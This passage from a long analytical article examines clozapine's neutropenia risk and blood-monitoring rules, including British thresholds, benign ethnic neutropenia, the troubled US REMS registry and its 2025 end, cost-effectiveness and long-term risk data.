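Part of that drop is an artefact. Only 9 of the 23 London episodes were life-threatening, and clinics would probably never have noticed most of the other 14 without routine tests. If every case in the older figure was life-threatening, adding non-life-threatening episodes in the London proportion would lower its fatality rate from 35% to about 14% without saving anyone. The remaining drop, from 14% to 3%, is more than fourfold. Earlier detection probably accounts for much of it, along with better treatment and more selective reporting in the earlier period.

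### What a false alarm costs

In Britain, each blood result is classed as green, amber or red. Green means treatment continues, and amber means more frequent tests and a smaller supply of the drug. Red, a neutrophil count below 1,500 or a white-cell count below 3,000, means stopping clozapine immediately. Two reds in a row put the patient on the Central Non-Rechallenge Database, a list of people who can have clozapine again only by special agreement. *Late-Onset Neutropenia in Clozapine Users*, an analysis of one of the British registries, reports that patients can also be listed after a series of borderline results or after one red that nobody followed up, and that in earlier years a single red was enough.

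Stopping clozapine can do serious harm. Silva and colleagues describe relapse into psychosis as almost inevitable. In The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Clozapine* (2025), a mother says her son had to stop after three years because of one red result. He did not sleep properly for three months and went through a "horrific rebound psychosis" before further tests allowed him to restart.

Most people on the list of patients barred from clozapine would not have been barred under US rules. Silva and colleagues report that only 566 (15%) of 3,731 entries over 19 years had counts low enough to meet the US threshold for stopping. When doctors restarted clozapine in 62 barred patients under agreements that applied the US thresholds, 59 (95%) continued successfully.

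Other restarts have gone less well. *Clozapine rechallenge and initiation despite neutropenia*, a guide for clinicians, cites a 2006 series from the UK and Ireland in which 38% of restarted patients had a second blood reaction. These reactions tended to be faster and more severe than the first, but nobody died and all of them resolved once clozapine was stopped. In published case reports, 128 of 203 restarts after neutropenia succeeded (63%), but only 3 of 17 did after severe neutropenia. Some of the gap between 95% and 63% may come from different definitions of failure, because a harmless dip counts as a failure under strict thresholds but not under looser ones. Doctors also choose which patients to restart, and the published cases are not a random sample of restarts.

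The London episodes are another reason why it seems too early to treat every mild fall in neutrophil count as noise. In six of the nine, the patient had previously stopped clozapine because of neutropenia, nearly always a milder case. People who restart after neutropenia are a small minority of clozapine patients, so six in nine is far more than one would expect if mild and severe falls were unrelated. Some of the earlier alarms may have been real ones that doctors acted on in time. The risk in any one restart may still be low, as the 59 successful restarts suggest.

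The original US system also kept a barred list, but it turned away very few people. According to *Effects of the clozapine national registry system on incidence of deaths*, the registry refused 28 patients at entry in its first five years and cleared 15 of them once it had more information. That left 13 people barred out of almost 100,000. The FDA abolished the list in 2015 so that doctors could weigh the risk for each patient.

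### A threshold that treated a normal count as a danger

Many people with benign ethnic neutropenia carry a gene variant called Duffy-null, which gives some protection against malaria. Silva and colleagues put its frequency at up to 80% among people of Black African or Caribbean descent in the UK and 65% among African Americans. Not everyone with the variant has low counts. The FDA estimates that 20% to 50% of people of African descent have benign ethnic neutropenia. People with the condition have normal bone marrow function and do not get more severe infections.

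Casetta and colleagues summarise a study of 12,760 patients that separates false alarms from real danger unusually well. It found that Afro-Caribbean patients were 77% more likely than white patients to develop neutropenia on clozapine, but their risk of severe neutropenia was not significantly different. A study of 272 patients found that Black patients had about three times the odds of a red result.

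Britain introduced lower thresholds for patients with benign ethnic neutropenia in 2002, but *Benign ethnic neutropenia*, a study of two inner-city hospitals, explains that a haematologist normally has to confirm the condition first. This requirement has limited the benefit. The Pharmaceutical Journal reports that when researchers tested 108 long-term clozapine patients for the gene, 26 (24%) had undiagnosed benign ethnic neutropenia. Silva and colleagues write that in another review, 8 of 18 Black patients on the barred list had the condition, and none of the eight would have lost access to clozapine under the lower thresholds.

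The US had no separate thresholds for people with benign ethnic neutropenia until 2015, a quarter of a century after clozapine was approved. FDA then acknowledged that the general rules had kept many African Americans from starting or continuing treatment. For people with the condition, it lowered the count at which doctors should interrupt the drug to 500 neutrophils per microliter of blood. A later review of the records of 160 US veterans on clozapine found that doctors had interrupted treatment 14 times because of falling counts, and that only two of those interruptions would have been necessary under the 2015 rules.

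### The harms outside the blood count

Clozapine can kill in several ways that a neutrophil count does not detect. It can inflame the heart muscle (myocarditis). It slows the gut, and the resulting constipation can progress to a blocked bowel and death. It also causes drowsiness and heavy drooling, which make it easier for saliva to enter the lungs and cause pneumonia. The FDA requires a boxed warning for myocarditis but not for bowel obstruction.

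Neutropenia now seems to cause only a small share of deaths among British clozapine patients. Silva and colleagues report eight UK deaths from clozapine-induced severe neutropenia since 1989. The Pharmaceutical Journal puts all UK deaths "associated with" clozapine at around 400 a year, among some 37,000 patients. That figure does not separate deaths by cause, and many of those people would have died anyway, since people with schizophrenia die at more than twice the usual rate. But if bowel obstruction caused only 1 in 100 of the 400 deaths, it would kill as many people in two years as severe neutropenia has in about 35.

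US reports show a similar pattern. FDA reviewed reports of deaths among clozapine patients from January 2015 to September 2023, and only 3% of the US ones mentioned neutropenia. This does not show that neutropenia caused 3% of deaths. Nearly half of the reports listed no medical event other than death, and among the rest the share is closer to 6%. Most of the reports that mentioned neutropenia also mentioned cancer or infection. Cancer suggests another cause, but neutropenia kills through infection. If nobody took a blood count before a patient died of pneumonia, the report would not mention neutropenia even if it was the cause.

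Neutropenia deaths are rare partly because of the blood tests. With 9 severe cases per 1,000 users and a fatality rate of 5% to 20%, the range for drug-induced cases in general, between 1 in 2,200 and 1 in 560 users would die. Myles and colleagues report a death rate of 1 in 7,700. A fair ranking would compare the other harms with the higher rate expected without testing, and neutropenia may then not be far behind them.

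*The time has come for revising the rules of clozapine blood monitoring*, a paper by European experts, makes the stronger claim that doctors overestimate the risk of severe neutropenia and therefore watch too little for myocarditis, pneumonia and bowel obstruction, which it describes as more lethal. The only source it cites for this is a cost-effectiveness analysis of blood-testing schedules, which is weak support for a claim about what doctors watch for.

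A survey of 196 US doctors who prescribe clozapine offers somewhat better evidence, though only 30% of the doctors approached replied. The FDA reports that most ranked neutropenia as the drug's top risk and that 89% wanted the compulsory training to cover all the important risks. In *Clozapine* (2026), the Mental Welfare Commission for Scotland, the official watchdog for mental health care there, tells clinicians not to "focus solely on haematological monitoring" and to ask regularly about constipation, a check that needs no laboratory.

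Compulsory tests can also increase attention to other harms, because they bring patients into a clinic. Emilio Fernandez-Egea, a psychiatrist in Cambridge, told The Pharmaceutical Journal that many people on clozapine are isolated and do not seek help, and that he fears relaxing the rules will end this contact. Clinics differ in whether the nurse who takes blood also asks about chest pain and bowel movements. To show that blood tests crowd out other checks, researchers would have to compare how often clinics make those checks under strict and loose rules, and the European experts cite no such comparison.

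## The single US clozapine registry, 2015 to 2025

As more companies began to sell clozapine in the United States, each ran its own registry, and by 2008 there were six. Doctors, pharmacies and patients had to enrol separately for each manufacturer's product, so changing supplier could mean enrolling again. The six registries shared a list of patients barred from restarting the drug.

In 2012 FDA decided to merge the registries into a single REMS, to save clinics work and make treatment safer. It approved the merged programme in September 2015 and gave the manufacturers 90 days to get it running. They had to combine the records of 50,000 prescribers, 28,000 pharmacies and 90,000 patients. CPMG's *Clozapine REMS* (2024), a briefing document from the manufacturers' joint group, lists eight companies in the programme, one of which was about to leave.

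### How a prescription was meant to pass

Under the 2015 design, a patient could get clozapine only after these steps:

1. The prescriber read the safety guide, passed a knowledge test and enrolled. This made the prescriber certified.
2. The prescriber explained the risk to the patient, took a first neutrophil count and enrolled the patient.
3. The patient had regular blood tests, and the prescriber's office sent each result to the REMS through its website or by fax.
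4. The pharmacy, which also had to be certified, requested an authorisation online or by phone. The system checked the certifications, the enrolment and whether the latest count was current and either acceptable or overridden by the prescriber. "Current" meant no more than 7 days old for patients on weekly tests, 15 days for those tested every two weeks and 31 days for those tested monthly.

Wholesalers could supply clozapine only to certified pharmacies, so no other pharmacy would have it to sell. FDA described this as a closed system in which every rule depended on the pharmacy's check. Without certified pharmacies, nobody could refuse a prescription from an untrained doctor or for an untested patient.

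### Ten years of partial enforcement

When the single registry launched, records did not transfer properly from the old registries, the new website had faults, and callers waited a long time for help. Many patients had trouble getting their clozapine. In November 2015 FDA extended the deadlines for certification, and in January 2016 it gave the manufacturers more time to make the programme work.

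From May 2016 pharmacies needed an authorisation to dispense clozapine, but the system checked only that the patient was enrolled and that their latest neutrophil count on file was acceptable. That count could be months old. In August 2016 the manufacturers estimated that 52% of patients would not receive clozapine if the system also required a current count. About 142,000 people got the drug from US outpatient pharmacies that year, so that requirement might have stopped treatment for about 74,000 of them.

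Many of those patients may have had a recent, normal blood test that nobody had entered in the system. FDA did not want to deny them the drug over missing paperwork, so it did not enforce the rule. The manufacturers encouraged pharmacists to phone the prescriber for the latest result instead. From February 2019 the system also checked that the prescriber and the pharmacy were certified. When the COVID-19 pandemic began in 2020, FDA let clinicians skip required blood tests if they had compelling reasons.

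In 2021 the manufacturers moved the programme to a new administrator. While preparing the transfer they found duplicate and incomplete records, and as a result every prescriber and pharmacy had to certify again and every patient had to re-enrol. The new system opened in November 2021 and again disrupted many patients' treatment. FDA responded the same month by suspending enforcement, and it never resumed it. FDA lists the rules in force at each stage:

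| Rule | Nov 2015 | May 2016 | Feb 2019 | Nov 2021 and Oct 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient has enrolled | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Patient has at least one count on file | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Latest count is acceptable, or prescriber chose to continue | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prescriber is certified | No | No | Yes | No |
| Pharmacy is certified | No | No | Yes | No |
| Latest count is current | No | No | No | No |

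The last row is the rule that "no blood, no drug" stands for. The single registry never enforced it.

The 2021 redesign also loosened the formal requirements. Prescribers now had to report only once a month, even for patients who needed weekly tests, and a pharmacy could get an authorisation if the latest form was no more than 37 days old. The original 1989 system had limited each patient to one week's supply. Under the REMS, pharmacies could enter up to 30 days' supply, although their guide recommended matching the supply to the interval between tests. Counts can collapse within days, so a monthly form would often have arrived too late, and a new patient's safety depended on the doctor reading each laboratory result and acting on it directly.

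Many people who needed to know that FDA had stopped enforcing the rules had not heard. FDA's *Joint Meeting of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee* (2024), the transcript of a public hearing on the programme, contains several examples. Elizabeth Rebo, who oversees pharmacy medication safety at Kaiser Permanente, a large health system, learned of the decision from the meeting papers. Her organisation had told her that the REMS was mandatory. Raj Narendran, a psychiatrist in Pittsburgh, had phoned colleagues on behalf of patients who had run out of clozapine, and he thought none of those colleagues had known either. Meanwhile, seven wholesalers were shipping the drug to uncertified pharmacies, 42 of which received it in October 2024.

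Doctors and pharmacists who knew that FDA had suspended enforcement were often still reluctant to depart from the rules. Jacob Ballon, a Stanford psychiatrist, said that FDA's term for non-enforcement, "enforcement discretion", made pharmacies fear for their licences. Brian Salvas of the pharmacy chain CVS pointed out that a typical pharmacist rarely sees a clozapine prescription and has little information for deciding when to make an exception. Psychiatric News' *FDA Panel Votes 14-1 Against Clozapine REMS* reports testimony about patients who relapsed or harmed themselves after a pharmacy refused a refill, often despite having had the required blood test. It also cites surveys in which 66% of prescribers reported trouble getting the drug for patients since November 2021. FDA was enforcing none of the rules in the table for almost all of that time, so suspending enforcement did not remove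 much of the burden.

### Wrong units and missing outcomes

Even without a gate, the registry could still have provided useful data. The manufacturers sent FDA seven reports on the programme between 2017 and 2024. The number of patients with a result in the severe range looks stable until the 2021 relaunch:

| Reporting period | Patients with a severe result | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| July 2016 to July 2017 | 94 | 8 |
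| 2020 | 241 | 20 |
| January to mid-November 2021 | 176 | 17 |
| Mid-November 2021 to November 2022 | 5,467 | 436 |
| December 2022 to May 2024 | 1,324 | 74 |

Most of the jump probably came from a mistake over units. The new form required the number of neutrophils per microlitre, but some clinics apparently entered the figure in thousands. A healthy count of 8,000 was then recorded as 8, which would be a medical emergency if correct. If genuine cases continued at about 20 a month, only around 250 of the 5,467 were real. From March 2022 the website made users confirm any count below 100, but doubtful entries continued.

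The number of patients with moderate neutropenia also rose, from 447 in the last period before the relaunch to 2,034 in the first period after it. Wrong units cannot explain this increase, because a healthy count entered in thousands always falls in the severe range. Some clinics were probably making other mistakes too. If FDA had been enforcing the rules, a healthy patient with a mistyped result could have lost access to clozapine until the prescriber signed a justification.

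The false cases also entered FDA's national database of side-effect reports, which researchers use to look for unexpected harms. By August 2024 the manufacturers had corrected or cancelled 380 of these reports and could not confirm another 5,766. In its own search of the database, FDA found 2,512 reports that were probably wrong because they gave a neutrophil count below 10 without the complications or change in treatment expected in a real case.

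Follow-up was even weaker. In the last two reporting periods, prescribers reported adverse events from clozapine-induced neutropenia in 319 and then 390 patients. Staff contacted the prescribers but obtained an outcome for only 7 of these roughly 700 patients. Three were still ill and four had recovered, one of them from a bowel problem, which suggests that the prescriber had misunderstood the question. Nobody reported a death, but with 99% of outcomes unknown, this is little evidence that none occurred. In the 1990s, by contrast, the original registry's staff had been able to count the deaths.

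The programme also lacked a reliable count of the people taking clozapine. In November 2021 an estimated 88,000 people received the drug from outpatient pharmacies, but pharmacies got authorisations for only 30,815 of them (35%). By mid-2024 the share had recovered to about two-thirds. The other third were taking clozapine outside the registry, and FDA concluded that it could not determine exactly how many there were.

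### Did patients have their blood tests?

By the registry's own figures, they nearly always did. From April 2022, more than 90% of the patients whose prescribers sent in a form had the expected number of blood results. Insurance claims suggest something very different. FDA used Sentinel, its system for studying insurance and health records, to examine about 207,000 courses of clozapine that began between 2010 and 2023. It looked for courses in which every gap between billed tests was short enough:

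| Share of courses | 2010 to Sept 2015 | Oct 2015 to 2019 | 2020 to April 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test in the 30 days before starting | 69.1% | 65.2% | 63.4% |
| Months 0 to 6 (weekly tests due): no gap over 10 days | 10.1% | 8.6% | 7.2% |
| Months 0 to 6: no gap over 33 days | 41.1% | 37.9% | 35.7% |
| Months 7 to 12 (tests due every two weeks): no gap over 17 days | 17.8% | 14.6% | 12.6% |
| Months 13 to 24 (monthly tests due): no gap over 33 days | 34.9% | 29.0% | 28.7% |

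Part of the difference is arithmetic. Six months of weekly tests contain about 25 intervals. If a patient has a 90% chance of being on time for each one, independently of the others, the chance of being on time for all of them is

0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.07

or 7%. A group of patients who had 90% of their tests on time could therefore produce almost exactly the 7.2% in the claims.

However, this explanation does not work for the looser standard. A patient on a weekly schedule has to miss four tests in a row to go more than 33 days without one. If patients had a 90% chance of having each test, about 1 in 400 would do this over six months. In the claims it happened in about 60% of courses, so many patients either went weeks without a test or had tests that do not appear in the claims.

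Both probably occurred. Hospitals and other institutions often receive a single payment for all of a patient's care, so the blood tests it covers do not appear as separate claims. FDA also counted people as new users after only 30 days without an outpatient supply, which probably included some long-term patients who had been in hospital. When FDA required six months without a supply, the share with no gap over 10 days rose only to between 12% and 17%.

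The registry's figure is probably too high, because it covers only patients whose prescribers sent in forms. After November 2021 nobody enforced the form requirement, and doctors who still filled the forms in every month were probably also more careful than average about the tests. Researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, working with FDA, counted tests in other claims data. In the first six months of treatment, when severe neutropenia is most common, patients had a median of 2.1 tests per 30 days, about half of what the schedule required. In the second year the median was 1.1, in line with the requirement of one a month.

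### Whether the programme reduced the risk

FDA wrote that neither it nor the manufacturers could determine how much the programme had helped reduce the risk of severe neutropenia. The programme had never been fully in force, its case counts were unreliable, and nobody had checked whether prescribers and pharmacies were complying. FDA's other studies could not measure the programme's effect either, because claims data do not identify which prescribers took part.

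In the Sentinel data, people who had not taken clozapine in the previous six months had a median of 3.8 tests per month early in treatment under the old registries, 3.5 in the first years of the single registry, and 3.1 from 2020 to April 2023. Testing declined somewhat as enforcement weakened, but most doctors kept testing. It is hard to say how much of the decline was due to weaker enforcement, because the last period includes the pandemic and the mix of insurers changed between periods.

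FDA gave more weight to its studies' finding of very few deaths and hospital admissions, even though many patients had fewer tests than they should have. The Brigham researchers matched 16,873 people starting clozapine with the same number starting olanzapine, another antipsychotic. In the first six months, the rate of hospital admissions mainly for neutropenia was 2.21 per 1,000 person-years on clozapine and 0.18 on olanzapine. This twelvefold difference rests on only about a dozen admissions. People who died before reaching hospital would probably be missing from the count.

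There is less evidence on deaths. FDA considered its study of 6,488 patients in the veterans' health system the most reliable. It attributed two deaths among those patients to clozapine-induced neutropenia, one with less certainty, for a rate of about 1 in 3,200. With only two deaths, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 27,000 to 1 in 900. FDA also suggested that doctors in the veterans' system test more regularly than others. If so, the low number of deaths there is weak evidence of what happens when patients miss their tests.

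### The November 2024 hearing

On 19 November 2024, FDA asked a joint meeting of two advisory committees, one on drug safety and one on psychiatric drugs, to consider the programme's future. Before the meeting, FDA (2024) issued an erratum to its briefing document. The erratum replaced the estimate that full enforcement could affect more than 45,000 patients a year with a statement that exceptions to the rules had given 64,208 patients access to clozapine during the last two reporting periods.

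The new number, 64,208, measures something different from the earlier one. It counts people who got clozapine under an exception over about two and a half years. One type of exception let a pharmacist dispense the drug up to three times a year if the doctor's form was late but the patient had a recent, acceptable blood count. This exception was a permanent part of the programme, so many of these patients would have kept their access under full enforcement. But the number leaves out people who were getting clozapine entirely outside the registry, whom full enforcement would have affected most. The advisers therefore had good evidence that the rules caused interruptions, but no reliable estimate of how many more full enforcement would cause.

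The committees voted 14 to 1 that safe use did not require prescribers to document neutrophil counts and pharmacies to verify them through the REMS. They also voted 14 to 1 that it did not require the compulsory training. FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee* (2024) reports that the majority thought the rules kept patients from a life-saving drug without making it much safer, and that other medicines with comparable risks did not need such paperwork. Jess Fiedorowicz, a psychiatrist in Ottawa, said that for some patients the greatest risk was not getting clozapine. Most members expected doctors to keep testing. Some thought that a few patients would miss tests but preferred that to leaving their schizophrenia untreated.

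Sascha Dublin, an epidemiologist at Kaiser Permanente, worried that testing might decline without the REMS. She still voted no, because ending the REMS would remove the duty to report tests but not the recommendation to do them. She thought that patients losing treatment through computer errors and misunderstandings was far more harmful than somewhat less testing would be.

The programme's design also made it hard to keep only part of it. James Floyd, who chaired the meeting, and Ballon had both arrived inclined to keep the training. But Cynthia LaCivita of FDA explained that compulsory training would also require certified pharmacies, to check that each prescriber had completed it. This would have preserved one of the main obstacles for patients who needed an emergency supply. Michael Dejos, a medication safety officer in Memphis, said he voted no because the training was tied to pharmacy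 certification.

The evidence that training was no longer necessary had a large gap. In a 2024 survey, certified prescribers answered 93% of the questions about severe neutropenia correctly, but they had all passed a test on the subject to be certified. Dublin objected that FDA should also have surveyed people who did not prescribe clozapine and prescribers who were not physicians. Megan Ehret, a pharmacy professor in Maryland, said non-physicians made up half of all prescribers.

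Walter Dunn, a psychiatrist at the veterans' health system in Los Angeles, cast both dissenting votes. He thought the REMS could still require blood tests in the first 18 weeks, when the risk is highest, as long as doctors and pharmacists could easily bypass the rule if it would keep a patient from treatment. He also wanted to keep the training and relax the rules in stages, checking for a rise in adverse events before each further step. Gopal Vyas, a psychiatrist in Maryland, said he would initially have supported an 18-week rule, but the testimony of patients and families had persuaded him that every barrier should go. Ehret objected that if pharmacies had to enforce the 18 weeks, each would make its own policy, and patients who restarted treatment would run into the same problems as before.

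Physicians who prescribed clozapine were more positive about the programme than the votes suggest. In FDA's survey of 196 of them, 68% agreed that the benefits of the required blood tests outweighed the drawbacks, and 64% agreed that this was true of certification. Most (77%) considered the tests clinically necessary, and about half thought the associated paperwork helped them talk with patients. But 60% reported that the tests frequently caused delays in getting the drug to patients.

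Neither the survey nor the hearing drew on a representative group. The survey covered only physicians who had prescribed clozapine in 2021 or 2022, and those who found the rules intolerable may have stopped prescribing it or never started. Many of the public speakers at the hearing had come because the programme had harmed them or someone in their family. Still, the survey suggests that the rules were workable for many of the doctors who had adapted to them.

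### Removal in 2025

FDA accepted the committees' advice. On 24 February 2025, it announced in *Information on Clozapine* (2025) that it no longer expected prescribers, pharmacies or patients to take part in the REMS or to report blood counts before a pharmacy dispensed the drug. *Clozapine REMS has ended* (2025), a notice from the pharmacists' association NCPA, said the update had come "with little fanfare" and asked pharmacies to report any trouble getting claims paid. The REMS formally ended on 13 June 2025, when all its operations ceased, as Psychiatric Times (2025) reported.

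FDA had already suspended the rules in 2021, so the change made little formal difference. It mattered much more to pharmacies that had never heard of the suspension, which could now order clozapine without certification and dispense it without knowing the patient's neutrophil count.

FDA still recommends blood tests on the existing schedule. The boxed warning about severe neutropenia remains, and patients now receive a new medication guide. FDA judges this labelling enough to keep the drug's benefits greater than its risks. ASCP, a society of clinical psychopharmacologists, noted that prescribers could now decide on testing according to each patient's needs. A doctor could, for example, continue clozapine for someone who refuses a blood test, which the REMS as designed allowed only with a formal authorisation.

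Dunn had warned at the hearing that ending the REMS might not change practice everywhere. Health systems such as his could keep their internal rules as long as the label recommended the tests, and community doctors unwilling to follow the schedule might still avoid the drug. FDA also gave up its only national list of clozapine patients, which was incomplete. Floyd had suggested studying the effects of any change in the veterans' health system or at Kaiser Permanente, where researchers could compare blood tests, severe cases and deaths before and after.

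## What monitoring cost and what happened when it was relaxed

Most of the advisers who voted to end the US programme believed that it did more harm by keeping patients from treatment than good by preventing infections. Clozapine reaches few of the people it could help. In 2023, about 148,000 Americans received it from outpatient pharmacies, only 12% to 18% of those who may have treatment-resistant schizophrenia.

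Other US records also show low use of clozapine. FDA cites a study of Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, in which doctors started clozapine in 5.5% of nearly 80,000 treatment episodes that met criteria for treatment resistance. In the veterans' health system, 5% of 134,000 patients with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder, a related illness, took clozapine between 2000 and 2021. Most of those veterans probably did well enough on other drugs. If 22% to 33% of them had treatment-resistant illness, clozapine reached 15% to 23% of the patients who needed it. Low use is harder to justify in suicidal patients, because clozapine is the only drug that FDA has approved for reducing suicidal behaviour in schizophrenia. Only 9% of 3,407 veterans with a past suicide attempt took it.

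### What patients lose without clozapine

The approval for suicidal behaviour was based on a trial that randomly assigned 956 people at high risk of suicide to clozapine or olanzapine. Over two years, 24% of the clozapine group made a serious suicide attempt, died by suicide or needed hospital care because of an imminent risk, compared with 32% of the olanzapine group. That is one fewer patient with any of these outcomes for every 12 or 13 treated with clozapine instead of olanzapine, though the confidence interval runs from one in 7 to one in 50. The result combines attempts, deaths and hospital admissions, so it does not show how many deaths clozapine prevents.

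The evidence on deaths comes from observational studies. *Clozapine and Long-Term Mortality Risk in Patients with Schizophrenia* (Vermeulen, van Rooijen and colleagues, 2018) covers 23 long-term studies with 1,166 deaths over 203,231 patient-years on clozapine. Pooling the five most suitable cohorts gave 7.34 deaths per 1,000 patient-years (95% confidence interval 4.39 to 10.28), and crude death rates were significantly lower on clozapine.

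Crude comparisons of death rates can make clozapine look better than it is. *Clozapine and mortality*, a Danish cohort study, describes one reason, survivor bias. Suicide is most common in the first years of schizophrenia, but doctors often prescribe clozapine only later. Patients who die early therefore never take it, and their deaths count against other treatments. It is also more useful to compare clozapine patients with other treatment-resistant patients than with everyone who has schizophrenia. *Clozapine and all‐cause mortality in treatment‐resistant schizophrenia* (Cho, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) found the evidence to that date inconclusive for this narrower group.

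But even a small benefit would matter. Suppose that patients' death rate on clozapine, 7.34 per 1,000 patient-years, would be 5% higher without it. The drug would then prevent about one death per 2,700 patient-years. With blood tests, neutropenia kills about 1 user in 7,700 over the whole course of treatment, so the benefit would exceed that risk within the first few months. Without tests, the earlier estimate is 1 death in 560 to 2,200 users, and the benefit would take between one and five years to exceed the risk.

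Even short interruptions in treatment also carry a risk of relapse, and after a gap the patient has to restart at a low dose because the full dose can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure or heart rate. A pharmacy that refuses a refill over a missing form can therefore set treatment back by much more than the missed days.

### How much of the underuse monitoring explains

The broadest evidence against strict monitoring is a comparison of the rules in 102 countries. According to the summary in *The time has come for revising the rules of clozapine blood monitoring*, countries with stricter rules used less clozapine but did not have a lower incidence of severe neutropenia. Lower use would be expected if monitoring deters doctors and patients. But countries differ in many other ways, and the neutropenia finding does not cover deaths.

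The supply of psychiatrists is one of those other differences. *Global trends in clozapine utilisation between 2014 and 2024* covers 75 countries and finds higher use where there are more psychiatrists. It measures use in defined daily doses, or standard adult doses, per 1,000 inhabitants per day. New Zealand, which has run compulsory blood monitoring with a central database for decades, had the highest use in 2024, at 2.99, against a world average of 0.46. The US figure of 148,000 outpatients comes to roughly 0.4 people per 1,000 inhabitants, so compulsory tests alone can't be enough to keep use as low as it is in the US. Over the decade, use rose significantly in 45 of the 75 countries and fell in 11.

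Reviews of what prescribers say differ on the main obstacle to prescribing clozapine. The European experts say the two most common barriers to starting it are the complexity of compulsory monitoring and doctors' exaggerated belief that patients will not turn up for tests. They cite a review by their statement's lead author. FDA cites a different review, of 15 studies, in which lack of knowledge or experience was a leading barrier among clinicians. That review also lists the burden of blood tests, serious side effects, staff shortages and patients who refuse to have blood taken.

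Training is a problem in some places. In one survey of 164 US psychiatry residents, only 18% felt very comfortable starting a patient on clozapine, and almost 40% cited limited experience and inadequate training. But in another survey, mostly at US sites, more than 80% of respondents thought their training was adequate. Clozapine is also hard to manage even without the blood tests. It causes more weight gain than other antipsychotics of its generation, and smoking, caffeine and infections can change its level in the blood.

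The US record offers a rough test, because enforcement of the REMS changed several times while the drug stayed the same. About 142,000 outpatients received clozapine in 2016, when FDA began to enforce some of the rules. The number fell to 130,000 in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, and rose to nearly 148,000 in 2023, two years after FDA suspended enforcement. The suspension may have contributed to this rise of about 13%, but the end of the pandemic could explain it equally well, and many pharmacies did not know about the suspension.

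These annual totals would miss much of the harm, because a patient who went without clozapine for three weeks still counts as one patient for the year. Prescriptions per patient were also steady, at about 13.4 in 2016 and 13.5 in 2023. This gives no sign of a large change in interruptions, although a few long gaps would hardly change the average.

The changes between 2016 and 2023 affected paperwork, while the recommended blood tests stayed the same except for the flexibility FDA allowed during the pandemic. Clozapine use stayed steady, which is fairly good evidence that enforcing the paperwork was not what kept most eligible Americans off the drug, but weak evidence about how many more would start if they needed fewer blood tests. Monitoring probably accounts for some of the underuse, but even without it, some doctors would not know how to use clozapine and some patients would not be able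 to find a psychiatrist.

### What it costs to prevent a death by testing

The European experts also cite a cost-effectiveness model from 2014. The modellers simulated a group of patients on clozapine for three years, assuming that 0.7% would develop severe neutropenia. They compared no testing with the British, American and European schedules of the time and with a hypothetical eight-week schedule. They measured the benefit in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), which count a year in poor health as less than a full year.

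All four schedules added less than one day of quality-adjusted life per patient. Preventing one death required testing more than 5,000 patients, and each quality-adjusted life year (QALY) gained cost at least $970,000. Health economists in the US often treat $100,000 to $150,000 per QALY as the limit of good value. The longest and most frequent schedules did worst.

These results depend heavily on how much testing lowers the risk of dying from severe neutropenia. If 0.7% of patients become severe cases and testing changes only the share who die, one death prevented per 5,000 patients implies a drop in fatality of

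(1/5,000) ÷ 0.007 ≈ 0.029

or 2.9 percentage points. The earlier adjusted comparison of fatality rates suggested a larger drop, from about 14% to 3%. If testing deserved the credit for all 11 points, it would prevent one death per 1,300 patients, and the cost per QALY would fall to roughly $250,000. That is still expensive, but it is a much closer call than $970,000, particularly for tests in the first months.

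The three-year horizon also biases the model against testing, because preventing a 35-year-old's death counts as at most three years of life gained. The modellers reported that their conclusion held when they varied the horizon. However, the model favours testing by covering only people already taking clozapine, which leaves out anyone who never starts because of the tests.

### How the risk changes with time

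The case for relaxing the rules is strongest for patients who have taken clozapine for years. Novartis had shown in the 1990s that most cases came early. Four large groups of patients now provide more evidence, though the researchers measured different things:

| Patients | What counted as a case | Early risk | Later risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | Diagnosis of severe neutropenia | 36 times the odds on other antipsychotics (first 6 months) | 4.4 times (after 4½ years) |
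| Australia and New Zealand | Count below 1,000 and clozapine stopped | About 67 per 1,000 patient-years (week 9) | About 0.5 (at 2 years) |
| US veterans | Count below 500 | 9.6 per 1,000 patient-years (first 3 months) | About 1 (years 1 to 5), 1.9 (years 5 to 8), 0.4 (years 8 to 13) |
| Japan | Count below 500 | About 12 per 1,000 patient-years (first year) | 0.18 (after 2 years) |

*Long-term persistence of the risk of agranulocytosis with clozapine* (Rubio, Kane and colleagues, 2024) used Finnish national records to identify 61,769 people with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder, of whom 14,037 took clozapine. Over up to 22 years, 1.37% of the clozapine patients were diagnosed with severe neutropenia, compared with 0.13% of patients on other antipsychotics. One in 3,559 people who started clozapine died of severe neutropenia. The researchers then matched 398 cases to 1,987 similar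 patients without the condition to see how the risk varied with time on the drug.

After four and a half years on clozapine, patients' odds of agranulocytosis were still 4.38 times those of patients who had taken other antipsychotics for one to two years (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 10.34). Testing could explain some of this excess, because clozapine patients have their blood checked every month, while a brief collapse in white cell count may go unnoticed in someone on another drug. Rubio and colleagues favour relaxing long-term monitoring because the remaining risk is small compared with the drug's benefits. *Clozapine-Induced Agranulocytosis in Finland, 1982-2007*, an analysis of 163 cases reported to the national medicines agency, draws the opposite conclusion, stating in its subtitle that long-term monitoring "is still warranted".

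The Australian and New Zealand data come from one of the two monitoring databases there and cover 26,630 patients and 2.6 million neutrophil counts from 1990 to 2022. Among patients new to clozapine, 0.9% stopped the drug within 18 weeks because of a count below 1,000, and 1.4% did so within two years. The weekly risk peaked at 0.128% in week nine and fell to about 0.001% by the end of the second year. The researchers called the remaining risk negligible and proposed ending routine tests after two years.

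A weekly risk of 0.001% is about 0.5 cases per 1,000 patients per year. That is very low, but people often take clozapine for decades, and over 30 years it would add up to about 1.5%, roughly the same as the risk in the first two years. Serious cases in this database also came later than some accounts suggest. The median time to a serious case was 17 weeks, and a quarter came after week 102. *Clozapine-Associated Neutropenia among People on Clozapine in Japan* (Trott, Northwood and colleagues, 2026) cites the database as showing that 99% of serious cases occurred within 18 weeks, but only about half could have occurred by then.

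The veterans' study gives the strongest reason to doubt that the late risk disappears. The FDA and the veterans' health system followed 6,488 new users for up to 23 years and found 32 severe cases during patients' first continuous course of clozapine. After reading the medical records, they removed seven cases that probably had other explanations, such as cancer treatment or laboratory error. Based on the remaining 25, the cumulative risk was 0.37% after one year, 0.53% after five and 0.98% after eight, so more than half of the eight-year risk came after the first year.

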